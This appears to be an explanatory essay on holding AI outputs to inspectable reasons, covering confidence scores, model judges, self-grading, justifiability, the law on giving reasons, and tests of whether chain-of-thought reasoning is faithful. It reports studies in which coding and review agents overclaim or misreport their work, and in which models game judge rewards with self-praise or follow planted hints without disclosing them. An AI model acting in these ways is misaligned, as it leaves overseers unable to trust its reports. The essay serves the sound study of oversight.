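# Holding AI outputs to reasons people can inspect, and keeping AI systems from judging their own work unchecked

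## Background: answers, reasons, confidence scores and judges

Overseeing an AI system includes judging whether a particular output is well founded. A system that answers a question can also produce an explanation, a pointer to evidence, a confidence score and a verdict on its own work. These usually come from the same program as the answer, so someone has to decide how much each one helps in judging the answer.

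The owner of an AI system is the person or organisation that deploys it and answers for the use of its outputs. Owners seldom build what they deploy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a company whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's AI system. The company offering the chatbot answers to its customers for a program whose inner workings it has probably never seen.

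### How a language model produces an answer

Most such systems have a language model at their core. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each word that could come next (strictly, each token, which is a word or part of a word). In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The program picks a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. Questions work as prompts because answers often follow questions in the models' training text. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin". The model's own words become part of its input, which will matter when a model grades its own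 answer.

A model learns to continue text during pretraining, by predicting the next word across a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that none of this writing is labeled true or false. Models get spelling right because it follows regular patterns, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model produces a plausible date. After pretraining, developers refine the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, outputs that an automatic check can confirm.

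Scoring affects how readily a model guesses. OpenAI compared two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older, o4-mini, declined only 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. A ranking that counts only right answers puts o4-mini first, but it is the worse model for an owner, because a wrong answer can be worded as confidently as a right one.

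### The case of clause 14

In an invented example, the owner is a manufacturer that uses a contract-review assistant on a forty-page supply agreement. A buyer at the firm asks whether the supplier can change its prices during the term. The assistant answers that clause 14 lets the supplier raise prices, adds a short explanation and reports 92% confidence. It then checks its own work and marks the answer correct.

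*ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on work of this kind, measuring how well they found the clauses relevant to 41 categories of legal risk. One of its measures counts how often a model wrongly answers that the contract has no related clause. That error is hard to catch because the reader has no clause number to look up. The manufacturer's answer is easier to check because it is a claim about an identifiable passage, which anyone with the contract and some legal training can test.

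The explanation is a rationale, meaning the text a system gives as its reasons for an output, whether or not those reasons produced it. For example, the assistant might write that clause 14 permits an annual adjustment of charges, and that an adjustment can go upwards. A lawyer can assess that argument, but it is a poor guide to how the assistant reached its answer, because a model can produce a tidy rationale for almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. One model answered "sugar cube" and then fitted every line of the riddle to sugar cubes, explaining "dark as night" as the dark coffee the cube goes into. Another model first wrote out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, in which it tried a pencil and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

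A rationale can be sound and still misdescribe how the output was produced. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, follows part of the computation inside Claude as it adds 36 and 59. One pathway approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the 1, the method children learn at school. That method does give 95, but the explanation was low in faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale correctly reports what caused the output. By Anthropic's account, the tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

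Evidence would give the buyer something to check. The assistant supplied no quotation, but if it had quoted clause 14 with its page number, the buyer could have compared the quotation with the contract. A certificate is material that lets someone else check an output without trusting the system that produced it. An exact quotation is a modest certificate, because it would let the buyer confirm the wording of clause 14 but would not show whether clause 22 caps the increase.

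The 92% is a confidence score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) distinguishes between confidence read from a model's internal scores and verbal confidence, the model's explicit statement of how certain it is, and treats the two as only partly independent. Internal confidence can be informative. In the paper's tests on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, errors fell as the internal score rose, after the experimenters had adjusted the score on a separate set of 1,000 trials. Someone who sees only a number on a screen can't tell which kind of confidence it is or whether anyone made such an adjustment.

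One simple recipe, which *CalibraRL* (2026) uses, averages the probabilities of the tokens in the answer:

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(o_t \mid x, o_{<t})$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *x* is the question with its documents, and each term is the probability the model assigned to token *o*<sub>*t*</sub> given everything before it. This method needs no extra prompt or repeated answers, but it can mislead. Suppose an answer has ten tokens. Nine have a probability of 0.97, and the tenth, the word "may" in "the supplier may raise prices", has 0.47 because "cannot" had a similar probability. The average is 0.92, so the buyer sees 92%, even though the model assigned the deciding word a probability below one half.

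The buyer presumably takes 92% to mean that the answer is very likely right. That interpretation depends on calibration, which means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct. If 100 contract readings are marked 92%, about 92 of them should be correct. Calibration is a property of a long record of answers, and measuring it requires settled cases and a formula. The manufacturer has only one number about one clause. Even if the system had an excellent record, that number would not show which of the hundred readings were wrong.

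Last, the assistant marked its answer correct. A judge is a person or model that grades an output. A verifier is a procedure or model that checks an output against a stated standard, such as a test suite for software or a proof checker for mathematics. A few lines of code could verify that the agreement has a clause 14 and that a quoted sentence appears in it. Deciding whether the clause lets the supplier raise prices requires a judge, and on the second pass the assistant judged its own answer. It had the same contract and the same training, and very likely its first answer was still in its input. A second pass can catch a slip because the assistant's wording is partly random. But if the first answer was wrong because the assistant misread a special definition of "charges" in clause 2, nothing about the second pass corrects the misreading, and the owner sees the word "correct" either way.

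### Why models grade models

People still commonly ask models to grade answers, usually with a second model as the judge. This is usually called LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes the judge as typically working from criteria or a rubric covering properties such as correctness and relevance. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, dates the term to 2023 and reports that people consider the method easier, cheaper and faster to scale than human grading. The survey still ranks human experts highest for quality and trust.

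A lawyer who needs fifteen minutes to check one reading of a clause would need 2,500 hours to check ten thousand, well over a year of full-time work. Other work has few competent graders, such as text in a language with few trained annotators, a long proof, or a change that runs through dozens of software files. Some of the studies in the survey report low reliability for model judges in those languages, so model judges may be weakest where human graders are scarcest.

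*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) accepts that model judges can be cheap but questions the usual argument for trusting them, which is that their grades match people's. The field has little agreement on what a human judgement of a text consists of or how to collect one, so matching human grades is weak support. This is also a problem for human graders, and anyone who proposes returning to them must address it.

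*Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (2026) applies this practice to contract law. Models draft contract clauses, and a council of three other models assigns each draft a level of risk. Each council member scores the draft, then ranks the others' scores without knowing whose they are. The top-ranked response becomes the council's verdict.

Coding agents, which carry out long programming tasks by editing files and running commands, often report on their own work. Developers rarely follow every step, so they depend on the agent's closing report of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 such reports from real sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). In one session, a user complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create them and reported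 that the change ensured the tables would exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

Code review shows the same gap. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models review tasks that included a security audit of a billing service and a decision on whether to ship a payments service. A script recorded which files each agent had read from. The criterion was lenient, since a single distinctive line from a file counted as reading from it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs the agent missed at least one file, and in 80.4% of those runs it either claimed a complete review or did not mention the missed files in its final response. Agents that made these false claims missed deliberately planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents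 that had read from every file.

That benchmark also relies on a model judge. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the responses into honest and misleading ones, and three of the twelve models tested are also Claude models. Smyth and colleagues gave the judge less room to favour them by providing the script's list of unopened files to compare with each response. The assistant that marked its own reading of clause 14 correct had no such list to check against.

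When developers use a model judge to supply rewards during training, the judge's weaknesses shape the trained model. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a model that simulates the environment in which agents act, learned to insert assurances of success into the tool results it predicted. The judge's scores rose, but the predictions became no more accurate.

### Judging one's own case

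The old legal rule *nemo iudex in causa sua*, "no one is judge in his own case", comes from Roman law, where an imperial decree of 376 forbade people to decide their own cases. The English jurist Edward Coke turned the idea into a maxim in the seventeenth century, and in Bonham's Case of 1610 he ruled that the College of Physicians could not judge a case to which it was a party. Later courts did not require proof of bias. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords held that the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, should not have decided a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, although nobody suggested that the shares had swayed him. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule calls the rule an exaggeration and a half-truth.

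Accounting has a similar rule, called separation of duties, which requires more than one person to complete a task. For example, the clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. Banks call this maker-checker, or four eyes. It is meant to catch honest mistakes as well as fraud, and it takes a second person's time on every transaction.

The legal rule mainly guards against self-interest, since a party to a case wants to win it. Separation of duties guards against self-interest by forcing a thief to find an accomplice. It also guards against blind spots, since a clerk who has misread an invoice is likely to misread it again.

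A model may not have interests in this sense. The contract assistant owns no shares and loses nothing if its answer is rejected. But training can produce behavior that does the same damage. Yang and colleagues mention SALMON, a method that trains an assistant on rewards from another model, in which the assistant began adding notes that called its own answers helpful or perfect. It could learn to do this without any wish to win, because the notes earned reward. The developers responded with a principle against judging its own performance, which is more or less Coke's maxim.

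Blind spots carry over more directly, because two runs of one model share every learned parameter. A second run is therefore much less of a check for the owner than a second clerk would be. Researchers have also measured a tendency in models to favour their own work. The reasoning in *Dimes* carries over too, and applying it requires no theory of how the model works internally. A manufacturer in a price dispute could hardly defend its reading of clause 14 by saying that the same assistant had produced and confirmed it.

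The manufacturer, like any owner, faces three questions. What would count as a reason for this reading of clause 14 that someone other than the assistant could inspect? If scores like the 92% had a long record of accuracy, could the owner rely on the number without the reason? If a model grades the answer, what must constrain the grading for a verdict of "correct" to count as evidence?

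## What kind of reason makes someone answerable for an output

A buyer who asks why the assistant thinks the supplier can raise its prices may want to know what caused the answer, or what makes it right, if it is right. Perhaps the contracts in the training data nearly always allowed increases under a heading like "Charges", and the heading made the model more likely to answer that the supplier may raise its prices. The answer is right if clause 14 provides for an annual adjustment, the definition in clause 2 includes the price of the goods, and no other clause blocks the increase.

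Philosophers distinguish a decision's motivating reason, which caused it, from a normative reason, which is a consideration that makes the decision correct, whoever or whatever made it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) describes a motivating reason as the one that moves an agent to act, from the agent's own perspective. It is doubtful that a language model has a perspective, so for an AI system "motivating reason" can only safely mean the factors that caused the output.

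A person's motive for a decision can have nothing to do with what makes the decision correct. For example, a banker might refuse someone a loan out of spite when the applicant could never have repaid it. The refusal was correct because of the applicant's inability to repay, which played no part in the banker's decision.

### Knowing the cause does not show that the decision is correct

Most guidelines on AI ethics call for transparency, meaning that people can examine how a system works inside. Some philosophers now defend a different standard, justifiability, which a system meets if it helps people understand why its decision is correct. A second model can generate this explanation afterwards, as an argument based on the decision and the facts of the case. No part of that argument has to match what happened inside the first model.

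Their argument is based on how learned systems work. A decision is correct because of facts such as a patient's need or the wording of a contract, but a learned system usually relies on proxies, which are variables that happen to correlate with those facts. Inspecting the system therefore reveals proxies, and someone who doesn't already know how they relate to the facts is no closer to knowing whether the decision was right.

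In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied an algorithm that a health-care system used to allocate resources to patients. The algorithm used expected medical spending as a proxy for medical need. Its estimates of spending were accurate and showed no racial bias, but at any given level of spending, black patients were much sicker than white patients, so it underestimated their need. Defenders of justifiability point out that knowing exactly how the algorithm calculated spending would not have settled whether its allocations were correct. That depends on whether care should go to the patients with the greatest need or to those who would benefit most. If it should go to those who would benefit most, expected spending might even be a fair proxy.

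The example also supports transparency, because nobody could have asked whether spending tracks need without first learning that the algorithm predicted spending. So does an example that Babic and colleagues use against transparency. They imagine a simple, open algorithm for allocating donated organs that weighs all the accepted factors properly but also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They rightly conclude that understanding a system is not enough reason to trust it, but only someone who looked inside would find the penalty. Information about causes seems more useful for exposing a bad decision procedure than for showing that a particular decision is good.

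A medical example shows what a normative reason can add. Dave has late-stage cancer. Chemotherapy might give him a few more years, but it would probably ruin his enjoyment of food, and in his community shared meals are much of what makes life worth living. His physician, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. The decision-support system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which correlates with his preferences and his susceptibility to side effects. If Susan learns only that ethnicity influenced the recommendation, she may well reject it, and Dave would get the wrong treatment. But if she reads that the side effects would take away something he values more than the extra time, she can see what she overlooked in her own notes about his background.

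Susan also needs this when the system has an excellent record. She has gone over her own reasoning and found no mistake. If she made none, the system is probably wrong this time, but she can't tell from its general record which of them made a mistake. Similarly, a prisoner refused parole is owed more than proof that the psychiatrist usually predicts reoffending correctly. He and his family want to know what makes him dangerous now.

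The risk with composed arguments is that the second model will also produce one for a wrong decision. The reply is that such an argument must contain some error of fact or reasoning, which a competent reader has a chance of catching. But an omission is harder to catch. An argument that clause 14 permits an increase could consist entirely of true sentences and never mention the cap in clause 22. The reader would find the cap only by looking for it, and nothing in the argument would prompt her to look.

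### Cases in which the cause matters

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Baum, Mantel and two co-authors take a different view of what the person using a system needs. Their example is Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses an automated system to rank job applicants.

The system ranks April, a black woman, last, possibly because of her race and gender. If nobody could have foreseen this, there may be no one to blame for excluding her, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

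Baum and colleagues want to close the gap by having a person make the decision, on the system's advice. That person is only properly responsible if she knows what she is doing, so she needs an explanation of the recommendation. They think explanations that give reasons work best, especially when her judgment differs from the system's recommendation. They also note that a person can be responsible for an action under one description but not another. Herbert might be responsible for "rejecting April's application" but not for "discriminating against April", if he could not have known about the discrimination. If he were given a respectable argument for the rejection, he would have no way of knowing that it was discriminatory.

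Researchers disagree about whether software can give an AI system's own reasons. Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the claim that current methods do so, while Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, argue that it can be fitting to explain outputs by a system's reasons. LIME, a popular method, also faces a technical difficulty because it fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case. Babic and colleagues compare this to a straight line that touches a curve at one point. The line for an applicant who was refused a loan will differ from the line for another applicant, and neither shows how the model works, so an explanation presented as the cause of an output may be a rationalisation.

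Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) make another argument, about knowledge, in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*. They consider a doctor who relies on an opaque system's correct prediction that a patient's breast cancer will return. The system could have malfunctioned, and the doctor could not have checked its output. From his perspective, his belief could easily have been false, even though he has evidence that the system is reliable. Philosophers call such a belief unsafe, and Schmidt and colleagues conclude that the doctor is lucky to be right and doesn't know that the cancer will return. A reliabilist, who holds that a usually accurate process is enough to justify a belief, would assess the doctor's belief more favorably.

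Two kinds of case help to compare these positions. In the first, the decision is correct by luck. Suppose Dave has a cousin of the same ethnicity and with the same illness who doesn't care about food. The system might wrongly recommend palliative care for him too. The argument about food still shows that palliative care is right for Dave, and once Susan has checked it against what Dave tells her, her belief no longer depends on the system. But only knowing what caused the recommendation would alert her to the possible mistake about the cousin. So a normative reason can be enough to settle one case, but an owner who plans to use the system on the next thousand cases needs to know something about what causes its recommendations, or at least to test for the effects of those causes.

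The breast cancer prediction is harder to check, because it is about the future and the doctor has no document to compare it with. He could assess an argument based on tumour size and clinical studies, but that argument would support only a probability, and the system may have detected something that the studies missed.

In the second kind of case, a good argument accompanies a discriminatory cause. Sam, who is black, applies for a loan with a credit score of 680. The bank's system recommends refusal and gives the argument that his score is below 720 and his income is in a certain bracket. A bank could reasonably apply that standard to everyone. But this system typically rejects similar white applicants only when their scores are around 660, and for them it cites that lower standard, which is also reasonable taken alone. Each banker sees only one file and its sensible argument, so none of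 them sees the discrimination.

Defenders of justifiability accept that this is unjust, but they propose to detect it by checking whether the stated arguments are consistent across many applicants. They doubt that looking inside the model would help much, because historical injustice makes race statistically informative about repayment, so even an accurate model may use race or a stand-in such as an address. They add that people judge human decision-makers the same way, by asking whether their stated standards were reasonable and consistently applied, without trying to read their minds.

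An audit of this kind would catch the bank if the bank has enough comparable files and somebody compares them. It would do little for April, because a company fills a senior post once in several years, from a handful of candidates who differ in dozens of ways, so there may be no series of decisions to check for inconsistency. Evidence about the cause, such as the result of rerunning the ranking with her race and gender changed, could reveal the discrimination in her case, if anything can. Sam can't do the audit himself, because he has only his own letter.

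### The testimony gap

Suppose now that the assistant's argument about clause 14 is sound. There is still the question of who is making it. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that nobody is, until a person steps in. Their argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to perform an act, and whoever performs it is answerable for it.
2. Machines cannot be held responsible for what they do.
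3. Machines therefore cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
4. So either a person vouches for an output or it is worthless as evidence.

The premise about assertion comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. He holds that someone who makes a claim commits to defending it with reasons, accepting what follows from it and giving up whatever conflicts with it. Anyone who claims that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium. The commitments also extend to action. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but isn't prepared to act on it, for example by grabbing a favourite toy and running. The child therefore doesn't understand what the words mean.

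Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines cannot be held responsible. On their view, holding someone responsible makes sense only if they could feel remorse or suffer punishment, and people recognise those states through faces, voices and bodies, which machines lack. They admit that this reasoning is controversial, but the rest of their argument needs only the conclusion, which most writers on AI ethics accept for one reason or another.

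Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks of Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red and is never wrong. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell that responds to red light. But the parrot doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green" or implying "coloured", and it can't be asked to defend itself. When a person reports that something is red, others can use what she said as a premise and refer any challenge back to her. When the parrot squawks, they can rely only on the fact that its squawks go with red things, and they are responsible for the inference themselves. Sparrow and Flenady accept that ChatGPT can often state that a red thing is coloured and not green, but say it still can't stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to.

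Sparrow and Flenady's last step seems too strong as worded. A squawk that reliably accompanies red things is evidence of something red, and a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature, though neither asserts anything. They would answer that the manufacturer or a standards body has already vouched for the thermometer, so early that nobody notices. That is often true, but it concerns who has to answer if the reading is wrong, and doesn't show that an unvouched reading is worthless to someone who has watched the instrument herself. It is more defensible to conclude that an output can be evidence even when nobody has given their word for it.

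A person who signs off on an output can vouch for it only if she has the right qualifications and position, and usually some way of telling whether the machine is working properly. She must also be able to give her reasons for relying on the machine to people entitled to dispute them. Her standing may come from a professional association or from a history of sound judgement. If someone challenges the output and she replies only that it came from the machine, she has offered an exculpation, or excuse, rather than a justification. Sparrow and Flenady borrow this distinction from the philosopher John McDowell. It matters in the manufacturer's office, where the easiest arrangement is to hold the buyer responsible for whatever the assistant tells her. If she can't read a contract well enough to check the assistant's answers, the firm can blame her for errors but still has nobody who can vouch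 for those answers.

Sparrow and Flenady concede that the person who vouches doesn't always need a full explanation of how the machine works. It may be enough that she has seen it work reliably over time and that her peers trust her judgement. So a lawyer who had checked several hundred of the assistant's readings could perhaps vouch for it without knowing anything about neural networks. But the people who rely on it must still be able to assess what its outputs justify. If police treat a system's predictions as grounds for arresting members of a minority that has long been over-policed, an expert's word that the system is reliable doesn't settle whether they should. The community can always withdraw its acceptance later, much as judges revise earlier decisions in common law.

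### Objections to the testimony gap

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have argued at book length that AI outputs do have meaningful content, which Brandom's account denies. If they are right, the assistant's sentence about clause 14 means what it appears to mean. That would weaken the comparison with the parrot, but the manufacturer would still have no one to hold answerable for the sentence.

A more practical objection is that accountability never depended on knowing what goes on in anyone's mind. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) describes accountability as a relationship in which an actor explains its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can ask questions and pass judgement. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, the paper holds that the forum judges the explanation it receives, regardless of the unobservable processes behind the act.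 It therefore treats an AI system as a "proxy actor" whose rationales auditors can examine, without claiming that the system is a moral agent. The practice of American appeals courts offers some support for this view. Babic and colleagues point out that an appeals judge looks for legal errors and asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, but doesn't try to discover the trial judge's true motives.

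The comparison has limits. The trial judge has taken an oath and can lose office, and an appeal court will set aside even a well-argued judgment if the judge owned shares in one of the parties, as Lord Cottenham did. Nguyen and colleagues' experiment shows another difference. They trained three models further on data that either followed or broke everyday social rules, then gave them dilemmas such as whether to reveal a secret. After the rule-breaking training, the models' rationales moved from safety towards self-interest. That helps an auditor trace conduct back to training data, but standing instructions to the model could override the pattern. If an owner can change the model's account of its reasons by editing an instruction, a forum that hears only that account is partly judging the owner's choice of wording.

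Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what software would need to take part in accountability itself. They use a common division of accountability into three phases: someone gives an account of their conduct, the other party questions it, and a judgement follows, possibly with sanctions. In their view, much of the purpose is control and learning, which don't obviously require remorse. A program could supply records, answer questions and adopt a corrected procedure. This fairly challenges any view that blame is the whole point, but it doesn't fully solve the manufacturer's problem. If the firm wrongly pays a price increase, it will want its money back as well as a better procedure, and the assistant has no money to repay it.

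### What the law requires

Legal duties to give reasons mostly concern what caused the decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require lenders that refuse credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. A statement that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. According to the rule's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see what a factor has to do with creditworthiness. The rule therefore requires motivating reasons, and a sensible argument that a second model wrote afterwards would satisfy it only if the argument happened to match the real factors. If race drove Sam's refusal, the letter about his credit score would not accurately describe the lender's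 reason, as the rule requires.

European data protection law supports the same conclusion. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. She had to be able to understand the explanation, so a complex formula would not be enough. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

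In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk doubts that counterfactual explanations give people much power when the state uses them. She imagines a child protection system that tells parents what they must do to get their child back, such as move house or give up alcohol. The parents would have little choice but to comply, and no way to question whether the advice made sense. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system to the public, including how it distributes benefits and burdens, by standards that citizens have settled politically. That justification would have to give normative reasons for the policy rather than for a single refusal.

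Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers both kinds of reason. It gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output in a decision that significantly affects them. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision procedure, which is a matter of cause, and the main elements of the decision, which could well include the grounds on which a human official defends it. The duty falls on the deployer, the owner in the sense used here, not on the company that built the system. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date of application. However, the right covers only certain high-risk systems, and an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The right may therefore have little practical force until those duties apply.

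None of these rules requires the explanation to prove that the decision was correct. Whether it was correct comes up when the person disputes it, and EU data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human look at them. It makes sense for the explanation to come first, because Sam needs to know what the bank acted on before he can argue that it shouldn't have acted on it.

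### Four separate requirements

An owner who wants to answer for an output has four things to secure, and securing one doesn't guarantee the others. The output should be correct. The account of how it was produced should give its actual cause. Someone other than the system should be able to check the grounds for the output. And a person or organisation should own the output, meaning they are ready to defend it and to put things right if it was wrong.

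How much each one matters depends on the use. For a single reading of clause 14, the manufacturer mostly doesn't need to know the cause, because a lawyer can read the contract and then defend the reading as her own. If the firm runs the assistant on ten thousand contracts, no lawyer will read them all, so the firm needs to know whether headings are influencing the answers. A lender in the United States must tell the applicant the true cause of a refusal, even when the refusal was plainly right.

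## Whether a model's written reasoning shows what produced its answer

A lender that has to report the true cause of a refusal might hope to find it in the model's chain of thought. The manufacturer might also hope to learn there whether headings are influencing the assistant's answers. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought before answering, and the text looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

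Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning as an account of what produced its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought. They estimated that 21.7% of them had a method or a safety claim that would fail if the written reasoning didn't match what the model had computed.

### Four conditions for faithful reasoning

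Barez and colleagues divide faithfulness into four conditions. Their running example is a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm by Pythagoras' theorem, adds the three sides and answers 30 cm.

Causal relevance means that the steps affect the answer. If someone replaces a step with its opposite and the model still answers 30, that step was irrelevant. Causal dependence means that the answer comes from the reasoning and not from something else. If the prompt contains a false hint that the three sides add up to 32, the model may apply the Pythagorean theorem as before, copy 32 into its last line and never mention the hint.

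Completeness means that the reasoning includes every factor that was critical to the answer, though it needn't describe every internal operation. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is incomplete, because it left out the pathway that approximated the sum. Soundness means that the steps meet the standards of correct reasoning, such as logic or law. A model's reasoning would be unsound if, for example, it worked out a triangle's third side as 16, then used 13 without comment when adding up the sides and answered 30, when the written steps give 33.

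The fourth condition, soundness, fits awkwardly with the others. A model that reasons badly but reports its reasoning accurately would be unsound but, in the ordinary sense, faithful. For this reason, Barez and colleagues concede that soundness isn't strictly required, yet they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to treat soundness as a separate question about whether the argument is good, which a lawyer can answer by reading it. The other three conditions concern causes, and testing them means changing something and seeing what happens to the answer, or looking inside the model.

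### Planting a hint

The best-known test adds something to the prompt that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice example questions in which the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave other reasons for the chosen option.

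The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that that result refutes the simple view that the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The reasoning may still contribute to the answer.

Anthropic's 2025 study, by Chen and colleagues, applied the idea to reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on twelve open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download. The procedure had four steps:

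1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changes and the new answer is the hinted option.
4. For those cases, have a classifier read the chain of thought and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

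Young used 498 questions, six kinds of hint and twelve models, which gives 35,856 runs with a hint. In 10,276 of them a hint written into the prompt had influenced the answer, and in 7,161 of those the main classifier found an acknowledgment. The disclosure rate, which Young calls the faithfulness rate, is therefore

$$\frac{\text{influenced runs that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all influenced runs}} = \frac{7{,}161}{10{,}276} \approx 69.7\%$$

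The remaining 3,115 runs followed the hint without acknowledging it. Across models, the rate varied from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained very little of the difference.

The calculation leaves out 25,580 of the runs with a hint. In 186 of them, the hint reordered the options, which changed the answer but added no words to the prompt for a classifier to look for. In the rest, the answer didn't switch to the hinted option. In many of these the hint had no effect, but in some the model may already have been leaning towards the hinted option, and the hint strengthened that answer without changing it. If a buyer writes "I assume they can raise prices?" and the assistant would have said yes anyway, the test can't detect the remark's influence.

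Young also planted only hints that pointed to wrong answers, and models may acknowledge correct hints at a quite different rate. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

In some of the cases counted as influenced by a hint, the answer may also have changed by chance. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt. Young ran each combination only once, at the setting that makes models least random. Repeated runs without a hint would show how often the answer changes anyway.

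### How the classifier changes the result

Young also scored the same 10,276 cases with a second method. A program first searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor believes", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three language models then voted on the cases without a match. This method raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%, and the difference was much larger for some hints.

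| Hint | Influenced runs | Claude Sonnet 4 as classifier | Phrase search, then three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| An answer the model supposedly gave before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automated grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

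The two methods disagree about the professor's opinion, which is among the least disclosed hints by one and the most disclosed by the other. They define acknowledgment differently: the phrase search accepts any mention of the hint, while Young asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the reasoning depended on it. If a chain of thought mentions the professor and then argues for option A on other grounds, the phrase search would count that as acknowledgment, but Claude could easily decide otherwise. Young didn't check either method against human labels, so neither figure can be taken as the true rate.

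The looser definition may be more useful to someone reading the reasoning to catch undue influence, since a mere mention of the professor would make that reader suspicious. But it is too loose for someone who wants to know the actual cause, as the lender does.

Young reports a 74.8% acknowledgment rate for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure for the same model, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. Barez and colleagues cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

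Figures are even harder to compare when studies use different denominators. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested eleven models and reported that they acknowledged hints in 20.7% of all ordinary trials (394 of 1,908). That total includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and so had little reason to mention it.

As a remedy, Mehta also tried instructing the models to look for hints and report them. Every response then reported one. But in a control experiment with no hints, the same instruction led the models to report hints in 68.2% of trials, and in another experiment it lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. An owner who adds such an instruction would get many more warnings but couldn't trust them much.

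The test may also be becoming less useful. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4 says that the model uses clues in the prompt much less often than earlier models did, which makes these assessments less informative. When clues influence few answers, the disclosure rate is calculated from a small sample. A post on the forum LessWrong about hint-based tests quotes this passage but argues that the tests still mostly work.

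### The reasoning and the answer the user sees

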